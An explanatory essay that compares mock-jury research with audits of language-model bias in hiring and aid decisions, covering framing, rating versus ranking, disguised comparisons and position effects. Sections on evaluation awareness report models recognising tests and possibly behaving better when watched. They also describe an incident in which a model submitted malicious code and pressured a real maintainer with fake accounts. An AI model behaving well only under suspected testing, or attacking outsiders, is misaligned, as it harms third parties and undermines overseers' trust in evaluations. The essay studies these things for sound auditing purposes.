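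The objection is a good reason not to describe an audit's result as "the effect of race". But the auditor still makes a well-defined change to the text given to the model. Tonneau and colleagues describe their cues this way, as features that a reader may perceive as indicating race or gender. If a model offers fewer interviews when the applicant's name is Lakisha, it is responding to something irrelevant to whether she can run a payroll. She loses the interview whether the model responded to her race, her supposed class or the spelling of her name.

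This reply holds only if the model should ignore the signal, which is easy to defend for a name on a job application but not for every cue. A person's sex can be relevant to medical advice, so a doctor reviewed the symptoms in Tonneau and colleagues' prompts and kept only cases where the right recommendation did not depend on demographics. Dialect is harder because, although judging someone's guilt by their grammar is indefensible, an employer hiring an editor of formal reports may legitimately care how applicants write. An auditor who finds a dialect gap for that job would have to show that it is larger than the job's writing requirements justify.

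## Decisions without consequences, and knowing that it is a test

Even when an auditor uses the employer's own model, a full résumé and a well-chosen name, no real applicant is waiting for the decision, just as the studies in *Lockhart* had no real defendant. Bornstein and McCabe call this the consequentiality issue. Better participants and longer transcripts cannot fix it, because a simulation whose verdict took effect would be a real trial. Bornstein and McCabe quote psychologists who asked whether anyone would take seriously a researcher who studied how heavy things feel by having people imagine lifting them.

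### Three complaints in one

Critics who say that mock verdicts have no consequences may mean that nobody goes to prison, that the jurors have nothing to lose, or that the jurors know they are in a study. Most mock jury studies have all three features, but a study can have one without the others. If students wrongly believe a disciplinary hearing is real, their decision affects nobody, but they may still feel responsible for the outcome. An extra jury that sits through a real trial gives up as much time as the real jury but knows its verdict won't count.

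The burdens on real jurors are easy to overlook. Mock jurors volunteer for an hour or two and receive money or course credit, whereas real jurors have to turn up even when it doesn't suit them, may serve for weeks on very little pay, and must give their verdict in front of the people it affects.

A prison sentence comes after the verdict, so it can influence the verdict only through what jurors expect to happen. It is therefore natural to vary those expectations in an experiment, and most experiments on consequentiality do so.

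### Five experiments with real and pretend verdicts

Bornstein and McCabe found only five jury experiments that directly tested whether people decide differently when their verdict has real consequences. The cleanest design would be to tell some real jurors that their verdict was hypothetical and then carry it out anyway, but Bornstein and McCabe dismiss this as blatantly unethical. In four of the five experiments, researchers instead told students that a pretend case was real.

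The exception was a 1974 experiment by Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel, who arranged for two extra juries to sit through each of ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. One extra jury was a random sample of the jury pool. The other consisted of people whom the lawyers had removed by peremptory challenge, which requires no reason. All the juries watched from the courtroom, received the standard fee and deliberated in separate rooms. The extra juries, which knew that their verdicts would have no effect, tended to convict more often than the real ones. But there were only ten trials, and the juries differed in how their members were chosen, so the real jurors may have been more lenient for reasons unrelated to consequences.

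Wilson and Donnerstein (1977) found the opposite. Their participants judged a student accused of stealing an exam and passing on the questions. Those told that the hearing was real convicted significantly more often and remembered more of the evidence. However, the participants were earning extra credit in a psychology course, and the researchers reported no check on whether those told the hearing was real believed it.

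Kerr and colleagues (1979) used a more elaborate deception. Students read the transcript of a vandalism case that had supposedly been moved from another campus because of publicity there. One accomplice posed as a participant and was excused for having read about the case, and another, in a coat and tie, played an official of the discipline committee. Only seven of the 108 students in the "actual" juries showed any suspicion or misunderstanding. Verdicts, recommended sentences and deliberation times in the "actual" juries did not differ from those of students who knew that the case was hypothetical.

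Suggs and Berman (1979) asked some students to consider a hypothetical plagiarism case and told others that the head of department wanted their opinion on a real one. The average penalty was the same in both groups. But students who thought their opinion might count gave lighter penalties when someone testified to mitigating circumstances, and students with the hypothetical case did not reliably do so. A researcher who had run only the hypothetical version would have concluded that such testimony makes no difference.

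Even this result may understate the effect of real consequences. Only 30% of the students with the "real" case had no doubt that it was real, and 64% doubted that their opinions would affect the decision. If only students with no doubt respond differently, the experiment could have detected less than a third of the effect.

Kaplan and Krupa (1986) had students judge someone accused of cheating on an exam that the students had also taken. Believing the case was real did not change the overall conviction rate, but it raised the rate when the evidence was weak and the students controlled the punishment. The researchers suggested that the students were reluctant to let anyone escape an exam that everyone else had to take.

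One experiment found pretend jurors harsher overall, one found them more lenient, and three found no general difference. Two of the five found that consequentiality changed the effect of something else in the case. That is a larger share than Bornstein found for student jurors (two studies out of 26) or for the way researchers presented the trial (one out of 11), but five experiments are too few for the comparison to mean much. None of the five, as Bornstein and McCabe describe them, varied the defendant's race.

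### MacCoun's reply

MacCoun knew of these conflicting results when he argued that no theory clearly predicts a difference in kind between real and mock jurors' reasoning. He considered four ways such a difference might arise.

Real jurors might try harder than mock jurors. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people with little motivation rely on superficial cues such as a speaker's looks, while motivated people weigh the arguments. A defendant's appearance should therefore sway mock jurors more than real ones. MacCoun answered that most of the evidence for the theory came from reactions to advertising, and that a mock trial is much more engaging than an advertisement. Bornstein and McCabe also report that mock jurors' deliberations about imaginary people can become heated.

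Convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are both worse in a real trial than in a simulation. Real jurors should therefore apply a different standard of proof from mock jurors, such as demanding stronger evidence to convict, only if realism makes one error worse by more than the other, and MacCoun saw no reason to expect that.

MacCoun's other two candidates were stress and accountability. Stress can make people panic when they have too little time, but trials are slow. People who must justify a decision tend to move towards their audience's opinion if they know it, and to examine their reasoning more critically if they don't. He thought a trial's audience would rarely agree on a verdict, because one-sided cases usually end in a settlement or a guilty plea.

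The experiments give this argument mixed support. Wilson and Donnerstein varied the defendant's character and attractiveness, cues that should matter more to an unmotivated juror. Bornstein and McCabe report no interaction between these cues and whether the decision had consequences. Suggs and Berman's result points the other way, since mitigating testimony had a reliable effect only when students thought the case might be real. The lack of theories that predict such a result is a weak reason to ignore it.

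MacCoun's four candidates also leave out a juror who guesses what the study is about. Guessing this has little to do with the stakes, since someone could take a mock trial seriously, notice that the researchers seem interested in race, and judge more carefully for that reason.

Research on gambling choices suggests that the size of the stakes can matter more than whether they are real. Bornstein and McCabe describe an experiment by Kühberger and colleagues in which people chose between a sure outcome and a risky one. The researchers varied the size of the payoffs, whether they were real, and whether the wording stressed gains or losses. The wording affected choices when the payoffs were large but not when they were small, and using real money made no difference. Unlike most gamblers, though, jurors decide for someone else.

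### Why stakes are a weak analogy for models

A language model's answer depends on its input, its settings and chance. If an auditor sends the same version of a model the same input as an employer would, with the same settings, the probability of a "yes" is the same whether or not the applicant exists. Real consequences can affect the answer only by changing what the model receives.

The model also has nothing to lose in either setting. Real jurors may lose wages, and mock jurors may pay little attention because they are only earning course credit, but neither applies to a model screening résumés. Its closest equivalent to effort is the amount of reasoning it writes before answering, which an auditor can usually set to match the employer's configuration. The worry that mock jurors don't try hard enough is therefore a poor reason to distrust an audit.

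A description of the stakes is different, because it is part of the input. An employer might mention in its instructions that a bad hire would be expensive or that a rejected applicant can appeal. The auditor should copy these sentences, because a few words about the top 10% of candidates substantially changed the results in Karvonen and Marks's audit.

Agents complicate this because they can look up information outside the prompt. A hiring agent with web access might search for Emily Walsh's former employer and find that it does not exist. The agent would then be working from different information in the audit than when an employer uses it to assess real applicants, even if the first prompt was identical.

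The analogy is much closer when it comes to recognising a test. A model's training data can include published bias tests and discussions of how a fair model should answer them. A short prompt with a conspicuous reference to race may resemble those texts more than it resembles the prompts an employer's software would send.

### When jurors notice that race is the issue

In *Race in the Courtroom* (2000), Sommers and Ellsworth found that a defendant's race did not influence White students' decisions in one mock trial, while Black students favoured defendants of their own race. They recruited 211 adults for their experiment on a domestic assault, described in the University of Michigan's *Study shows how race influences jury decisions*. In the version without racially charged language, White mock jurors convicted the Black defendant more often than the White one and rated him as more aggressive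 and violent. Black mock jurors were more lenient towards a defendant of their own race with or without such language.

The researchers called the variable "race salience", which Sommers and Ellsworth later defined as anything about a trial that makes White jurors concerned about racial bias. In The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, they wrote that the distinction also helped reconcile conflicting earlier studies of White jurors.

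*Reducing White Juror Bias* (2009) supports this explanation. It again found that making race salient reduced White jurors' bias against a Black defendant. Jurors' racist beliefs were associated with their verdicts only when race was not salient, which suggests that making race salient led prejudiced jurors to stop acting on their beliefs, not to give them up. However, *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias*, which tested a special instruction for jurors, did not reproduce the original pattern of bias, even among people who received an ordinary instruction. The effect may therefore depend on the case or the sample.

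If the effect is real, a mock jury study that draws attention to race can miss a bias that would appear in an ordinary trial. The study would be accurate for a trial in which the lawyers argue about racism, because those jurors would also be guarding against bias. Likewise, an audit prompt that warns against discrimination is unrealistic only if the employer's prompt contains no such warning.

### Prompts that look like a gender-bias test

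In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) looked for a similar effect in six open models. They gave the models phrases about physical attributes, such as having a moustache or long hair, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", counting related forms such as "him" and "hers". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction or question. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the attribute. Another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

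To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total:

½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. For example, if "he" falls from 60% to 35%, "she" rises from 20% to 25% and "they" rises from 20% to 40%, the distance is 0.25. For most models, the average was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where mentioning gender had very little effect.

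Prompts that looked more like a gender-bias test consistently made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Gao and Kreiss also reran two published bias tests with gender made more prominent in the prompts, and the bias scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

One weakness of the design is that asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the question as well as making gender prominent. A model asked for a "word" has no particular reason to answer with a pronoun. But this difference would not easily explain the rise of "they", because a model that simply followed the request for a gendered pronoun should have moved towards "he" or "she".

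As in Sommers and Ellsworth's work, drawing attention to the subject reduced the expected bias, but the causes could be different. White jurors may worry about seeming prejudiced. Gao and Kreiss point out that a model might only have learned that texts about gender bias tend to use neutral pronouns, and they see no need to assume that it recognises an evaluation. Removing the usual signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice format, might therefore not solve the problem if the word "gender" remained.

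This makes it harder to interpret audits that state race outright. Tamkin and colleagues found larger race effects with labels than with names, but a label makes race both clearer and more prominent, and their audit could not separate the two explanations.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this ability systematically, in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of interactions with language models from 61 sources and asked nine models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of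 agents at work.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts. They selected up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, rather than asking every model the same five as Needham and colleagues had, because a question that worked well on one model could work badly on another. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

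Part of this ability may come from superficial differences between the two sets of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real interactions, and the rest were agent sessions. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. Writing style also affected the scores. All the models rated real transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores for real interactions. A model might find a one-paragraph hiring prompt easier or harder to classify than these transcripts.

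Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. To study whether a model considers this possibility unprompted, researchers often read its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing and reports that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

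A model can identify a test when asked much more often than it mentions the possibility unprompted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated cybersecurity tasks whose real purpose was to test whether the models would attack outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

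### Telling a model that the target is real

The same investigation includes a rare test of how a model responds to evidence that its actions have real consequences. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, it often described the maintainer as simulated.

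The institute's researchers replayed the incident without internet access, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. In October 2026, they reported that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

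When asked directly, the model said more often that an attack would harm a real person as it received more evidence, but it kept attacking. An auditor therefore cannot find out whether a hiring model would decide differently about real people by asking whether it thinks the applicants are real. However, the experiment tested an agent pursuing a difficult technical goal, and a model that gives a single yes or no about a résumé may be more consistent in what it says and does.

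Järviniemi and colleagues also distinguish a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its suspicion that its conduct is being tested. The belief may make it behave worse, because it treats the harm as imaginary, while the suspicion may make it behave better. In a bias audit, a model could be careless about fictional applicants if it thinks the setting is simulated, but careful to treat them equally if it suspects a test.

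Newer Anthropic models behaved much better in the simulated cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised much more often that the tasks were tests of their conduct, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

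### From recognising a test to behaving differently

Recognition distorts an audit only if it changes the contrast between groups. Suppose that a model treats a share *r* of the audit's prompts as tests and a share *f* of real prompts as tests. Its contrast is *T* when it treats a prompt as a test and *U* when it does not. The audit then measures *rT* + (1 − *r*)*U*, while the contrast in real use is *fT* + (1 − *f*)*U*. Subtracting one from the other gives the audit's error:

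(*r* − *f*) × (*T* − *U*)

This assumes that the prompts the model takes for tests are otherwise like the rest. The error is zero if the model behaves the same way in both cases, however good it is at recognising tests. It is also zero if the model mistakes real prompts for tests as often as it recognises the audit's. Here are some imaginary results for a model with a six-point gap when it does not suspect a test:

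| Contrast when the model suspects a test | Audit prompts treated as tests | Real prompts treated as tests | Contrast in the audit | Contrast in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 10% | 1.2 points | 5.4 points |
| 0 points | 80% | 80% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 6 points | 80% | 10% | 6 points | 6 points |

Only the model in the top row would mislead the auditor. The middle row could occur in practice, because an employer's screening prompt may be as short and formulaic as an auditor's, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models describe real use as a simulation.

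High scores on *EvalDetectBench* suggest that *r* and *f* can differ, but they give no information about *T* − *U*. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives only weak evidence about *T* − *U*, because the prompts that look most like tests may also contain the clearest signals of race, or the weakest candidates.

An experiment can do better by changing what the model is told. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this while studying whether models' answers lean towards their own values, which is different from racial or gender bias. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested. Before the sentence was added, most of the models had shown few signs of suspecting a test. The researchers argued that the announcement should have made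 no difference if the models had already recognised the test, but it might still have affected models that suspected one and were not certain.

The result shows that models can behave differently when someone tells them they are being tested, but not that they do so when they have to infer it. The announcement may simply act as an instruction to be careful.

With open models, researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by removing an internal direction for it, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such directions altered safety-related behaviour. But in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing recognition in two models did not increase their self-preservation bias, as it should have if recognition had been masking the bias. Researchers therefore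 have to measure the effect of recognition for each model and each kind of bias.

For a hiring audit, the most direct evidence would come from sending the same résumés under the same names with and without signs of a test. One version could include an announcement like the one in *Value Leakage*, and another an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to show how much any added sentence changes the answers. The auditor would measure how much the gap between Emily and Lakisha changes. The auditor should then try subtler cues, for example by comparing an obvious fairness test with a disguised audit that hides the comparison among other differences, or with a copy of the system running on live cases.

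Auditors may also be able to build tests that models cannot recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. In the formula, this brings *r* close to *f*, so the auditor no longer needs to know how the model would behave if it suspected a test. An auditor could check a hiring audit in the same way by mixing its prompts with real screening prompts and asking the model to sort them. If the model could not sort them even when asked, it would be unlikely to recognise the audit prompts as a test and respond to them differently for that reason.

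## How the question is asked: ratings, rankings and disguised comparisons

Auditors also have to choose whether to ask a model for a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of several applicants. Jury researchers face a similar choice. A criminal jury returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty, but studies often ask participants how likely the defendant is to be guilty, or what sentence he deserves. Bornstein lists the choice between verdicts and ratings among the main concerns about jury simulations, and Diamond included inappropriate outcome measures among the six weaknesses she identified.

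### From ratings to verdicts

Ratings can detect effects that verdicts miss. A juror who goes from fairly sure that a defendant is innocent to undecided will still acquit, so only a rating records the change. In a meta-analysis, Mitchell and colleagues found more racial bias in guilt ratings and recommended sentences than in verdicts, though Hunt points out that jurors do not decide the sentence in most jurisdictions.

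A difference in ratings may change many verdicts or none. Suppose that ten mock jurors rate a White defendant's guilt at 30, 40, 50, 66, 67, 68, 69, 80, 85 and 90 out of 100. Ten similar jurors read the same case with a Black defendant, and each rating is exactly five points higher. The number of convictions depends on how sure the jurors need to be:

| Jurors convict at a rating of | White defendant | Black defendant |
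|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 70 or more | 3 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 75 or more | 3 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Four of the ratings are just below 70, so the five-point difference changes four verdicts at that threshold and none at the others. Real jurors have different thresholds, which smooths out such jumps, but an employer may apply one cutoff to every applicant.

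Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the same problem in hiring. They prepared 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, removing required qualifications from some and adding preferred ones to others. Four open models judged them in six formats, including a yes-or-no decision and a score out of 100. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

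Roy and colleagues then looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore roughly corresponds to a yes from MiniMax-M3 and a no from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff had a balanced accuracy of only about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

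An average score can also hide changes in individual scores. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes. But GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, on opposite sides of that model's cutoff. The researchers chose this example afterwards from many comparisons, so it may be noise.

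Scores are still useful for finding small effects. In the same study, models weighted required qualifications differently in 39 of 56 job-model combinations when they gave scores, compared with 15 when they answered yes or no. Tamkin and colleagues' method of measuring the probability of a "yes" is a good compromise, because the auditor asks the model for the actual decision but can still detect small shifts. But an auditor needs the employer's cutoff to work out how many applicants lose an interview.

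### Eight audits that disagree

Recruiters, unlike jurors, also compare candidates with one another. An audit can present one candidate per prompt or several, and Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that such differences in format can explain why audits reach conflicting results. He lists eight earlier audits: Tamkin et al., Gaebler et al., Salinas et al., Armstrong et al., Nghiem et al., Haozhe An et al. (2024), Jiafu An et al. (2025) and Lippens.

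| Audit | What the model did | Candidates per prompt | Models | Groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin | Decided yes or no | One | Claude 2.0 | Women and minorities |
| Gaebler | Rated | One | 11 | Women and minorities |
| An (2024) | Decided | One | 5 | Advantaged groups |
| Salinas | Rated | One | 6 | Advantaged groups |
| Lippens | Rated | One | GPT-3.5 | Advantaged groups |
| Armstrong | Rated | One | GPT-3.5 | Advantaged groups |
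| An (2025) | Rated | Several | 5 | Mixed |
| Nghiem | Rated and decided | One and several | GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B | Mixed |

The table doesn't fit Lukk's explanation well. Six of the eight audits presented one candidate at a time, and those six split two to four, so the number of candidates in the prompt can't explain their disagreement.

The age of the models is a rival explanation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used the same question for every model, and its only 2023 model showed the opposite racial gap to many later ones. But age can't be the whole answer either, because audits of GPT-3.5 alone have produced conflicting results.

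The best evidence for an effect of format comes from Nghiem and colleagues. They found that the same models favored women when choosing from a set of job candidates, but offered women less than equally qualified men when setting a salary for one candidate at a time. However, the researchers changed both the question and the number of candidates, so the results can't show which of the two mattered.

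### Rating, ranking and dividing $10,000

Lukk designed FairFund-Bench to vary the format while keeping the cases the same. The cases are requests for financial help, modelled on 1.3 million appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Lukk wrote 15 situations by hand, five each about medical costs, rent and education, and gave each five versions that differ in what caused the need. In one rent appeal, the writer has lost work because they have no car. The first version gives no reason. In the second, an accident damaged the car, and in the third, the owner put off repairs until it broke down. In the last two, the owner crashed it and was charged with drunk driving, but only in one did the owner seek counselling afterwards.

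Combining these 75 texts with four racial groups and two genders gives 600 appeals, in which only the names signal race and gender. Lukk used 40 names that survey respondents had rated as similarly competent and hardworking, which reduces some of the unwanted associations names carry.

Fourteen models from seven companies rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two, four or five appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set.

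In the rating task, the models gave minority claimants higher scores than White ones, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the ranking task, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind White ones, or one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, with a 95% interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no difference.

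The direction of the effect clearly reversed between ratings and rankings only for Asian claimants. Black claimants gained the most from ratings but had no detectable penalty in rankings. All of these effects are small.

The design also does not show what caused the reversal. The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them in sets, so the change could come from the type of answer or from the presence of other claimants. Asking models to rate four appeals in one prompt would help separate the two explanations.

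### How to hide a comparison and still measure it

FairFund-Bench partly examines whether the model can detect what the auditor is comparing. In a transparent set, the appeals are identical except for the names, so the purpose is easy to guess.

A disguised set gives each name a different situation. That seems to ruin the comparison, since Emily may get more money than Lakisha because her roof fell in. The solution is to rotate the names across several prompts. Here is an imaginary example with four rent appeals, in an arrangement that Lukk used:

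| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emily, car: $2,090 | Lakisha, layoff: $2,970 | Maria, flood: $3,470 | Mei, rent rise: $1,470 |
| 2 | Lakisha, flood: $3,470 | Emily, rent rise: $1,590 | Mei, car: $1,970 | Maria, layoff: $2,970 |
| 3 | Maria, rent rise: $1,470 | Mei, flood: $3,470 | Emily, layoff: $3,090 | Lakisha, car: $1,970 |
| 4 | Mei, layoff: $2,970 | Maria, car: $1,970 | Lakisha, rent rise: $1,470 | Emily, flood: $3,590 |

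We can't learn much from any single prompt. Emily gets $880 less than Lakisha in the first prompt and $2,120 more in the fourth, mostly because this model gives more for floods and layoffs than for cars and rent rises. But over the four prompts, each name appears once with every situation and once in every position, so the effects of the situations cancel out in the averages, as would any bonus for being listed first. Emily averages $2,590 and each of the others $2,470, a difference of $120.

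Statisticians call this arrangement a Graeco-Latin square. It works if the effects of name, situation and position add together. If the model favoured Emily only when her home had flooded, the average would still show a gap, but not that it came only from the flood cases. Real awards also vary for other reasons, so the auditor needs many such squares.

### What the disguise changed

In the transparent sets, where the four appeals differed only in the names, the typical model always gave every claimant the same amount. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, doing so in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In the disguised sets, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time when race varied and 28% of the time when gender varied.

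The average racial gap grew accordingly, from $36 in transparent sets to $121 in disguised ones, and the gender gap grew from $25 to $102. With four claimants, the average award is $2,500, so a $121 gap is about 5% of it.

Lukk calculated these figures by averaging the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so they don't mean that White claimants received $121 more or less than others. If one model favoured White claimants by $121 and another favoured Black claimants by the same amount, the average would still be $121.

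Ignoring direction also means chance can only push the average up. Suppose a model has no racial preference, but its awards vary with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to the situation. In the disguised sets that varied race, each group had 120 awards per model, so the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about $65 and an average size of about $50. An equal split has none of this noise. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise rather than hidden bias. Lukk could have estimated how much by running placebo sets, in which all four names come from the same group.

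The reason for a claimant's need affected the amount given much more than race or gender did. Models gave people whose troubles had an outside cause $469 more than people whose own choices had caused their troubles, and gave those people $691 more than claimants with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. These amounts also depend on the prompt's wording. In disguised sets, the typical model's gap between outside and self-inflicted causes rose from $165 to $381 when the prompt asked who was "most deserving of support".

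Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise an audit, they may have learned how to respond to prompts that resemble bias tests, or they may be right to treat identical appeals the same way. He notes that they rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the need varied, which suggests a special response to race and gender. But the cause of someone's need is arguably relevant to who should get the money, while a name is not. A fairer check would vary a detail that is as irrelevant as a name but unrelated to race or gender.

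### Four candidates with different hobbies

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they combined 12 basic profiles, such as résumés or credit files, with Lukk's 40 names. The models rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran told the models that ties were allowed in the rankings.

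They used four kinds of ranking prompt:

| Profiles in the prompt | What else differed | Share of prompts tied |
|---|---|---|
| The same profile four times | Race suggested by the name | 100% |
| The same profile four times | Hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% |
| Four profiles of different quality | Race suggested by the name | 0% |
| Four profiles of different quality | Nothing relevant, with names from one group | 0% |

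The second row is the important control. If the models tied candidates of different races only to conceal a racial preference, we would not expect them to tie candidates with different hobbies too. They tied both kinds of pair every time, so a tie is not evidence of a hidden preference.

A tie also doesn't show that the models have no preference. When asked what the prompts were for, the models called the hobby prompts fairness tests 89% of the time, the same rate as for the racial prompts. They may have tied the candidates because the profiles were identical or because the prompts looked like tests, and the experiment can't separate these reasons. A transparent ranking that ends in a tie provides no estimate of how the model would treat candidates who differ, as real applicants do.

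Lukk did not allow tied rankings, but some models gave them anyway. Ties appeared in 6.8% of transparent sets that varied race and 13.6% of those that varied gender, but far less often in disguised sets. Lukk excluded these answers from the main results and showed that counting them as ties barely changed the estimates. Other auditors who discard invalid answers should make the same check, because the discarded answers may be the ones that treated everyone equally.

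### Does the reversal appear in hiring, lending and triage?

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering every combination of four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), three fields and three formats. If there were no real differences, about two of the 36 would still look significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore applied a stricter standard to all 36, and none met it. Their main test, chosen in advance, compared the rating and ranking results for Black job applicants. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

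A small preference for Black applicants in ratings is still quite plausible for hiring and lending, though there was hardly any in triage. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 rating points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's 0.09, and four of the five models rated them higher. In lending, the advantage was almost identical, at 0.045 points. Both intervals exclude zero when considered alone. The preference may also depend on the models' settings. When the researchers switched on reasoning in two models, the advantage for Black job applicants in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

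The first ranking results were too imprecise to be of much use. The estimate for Black job applicants ranged from 0.15 places behind White applicants to 0.20 ahead. The researchers then added 600 disguised sets to the original 150, which narrowed the range to between 0.044 behind and 0.060 ahead. Because the profiles in a disguised set differ, an auditor needs far more prompts to detect a small effect of the names.

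The larger sample rules out a hiring penalty as big as Lukk's 0.067 places for Black applicants relative to White ones. Lukk, however, reported that penalty for Asian claimants and found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, the difference between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, wide enough to include a reversal like Lukk's. The rankings in lending and triage were also too imprecise to exclude a penalty as big as Lukk's.

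The researchers also reran Lukk's original aid appeals on their five models. Asian claimants came 0.064 places behind in rankings, and Black claimants gained 0.193 points in ratings. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. The reversal may be specific to charitable appeals, or to the way Lukk wrote them, but these results are too uncertain to establish either.

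### The effect of coming first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more than race or gender, but its effect was large enough to distort an audit that ignored it.

Rozado (2026) found a larger effect in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He asked 20 models to choose between two people with different documents, such as two mortgage applications, and then repeated each choice with the gender labels swapped. This is a two-case version of a disguised comparison. When being chosen was desirable, the models picked women 56.4% of the time and the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. Differences by ethnicity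 were tiny.

An auditor who always listed Emily before Lakisha could find a 14-point gap that had nothing to do with their names. Rozado avoided this problem for gender by swapping the labels, but he left the documents in the same order. His estimate of the position effect is therefore reliable only if the stronger documents did not come first more often than second.

Rozado's results also depended on what the models were choosing people for. When the choice was unwelcome, such as whom to lay off or evict, models chose men only slightly more often than women (51.3%), and order mattered much less or not at all. An auditor who finds that a model prefers women for promotion can't assume it will avoid choosing them for layoffs to the same extent.

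Position effects don't have a consistent direction. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured résumés listed later. When the better of two résumés came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested much longer lists, of up to 160 options, and found that models favoured early options, more so as the lists grew. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for position and has to balance the order instead. This is easy for pairs. *Small Changes, Big Impact* ran every comparison in both orders, allowed ties and averaged the results.

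Balancing the order isolates the effect of a name, but it can hide a disparity that exists in practice. Suppose an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically and the model favours those near the top. If one group's surnames tend to come earlier in the alphabet, that group will get more interviews, even though the names themselves don't affect the model's choices. To detect this, the auditor also has to run the applications in the order the software uses.

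### What the two audits support together

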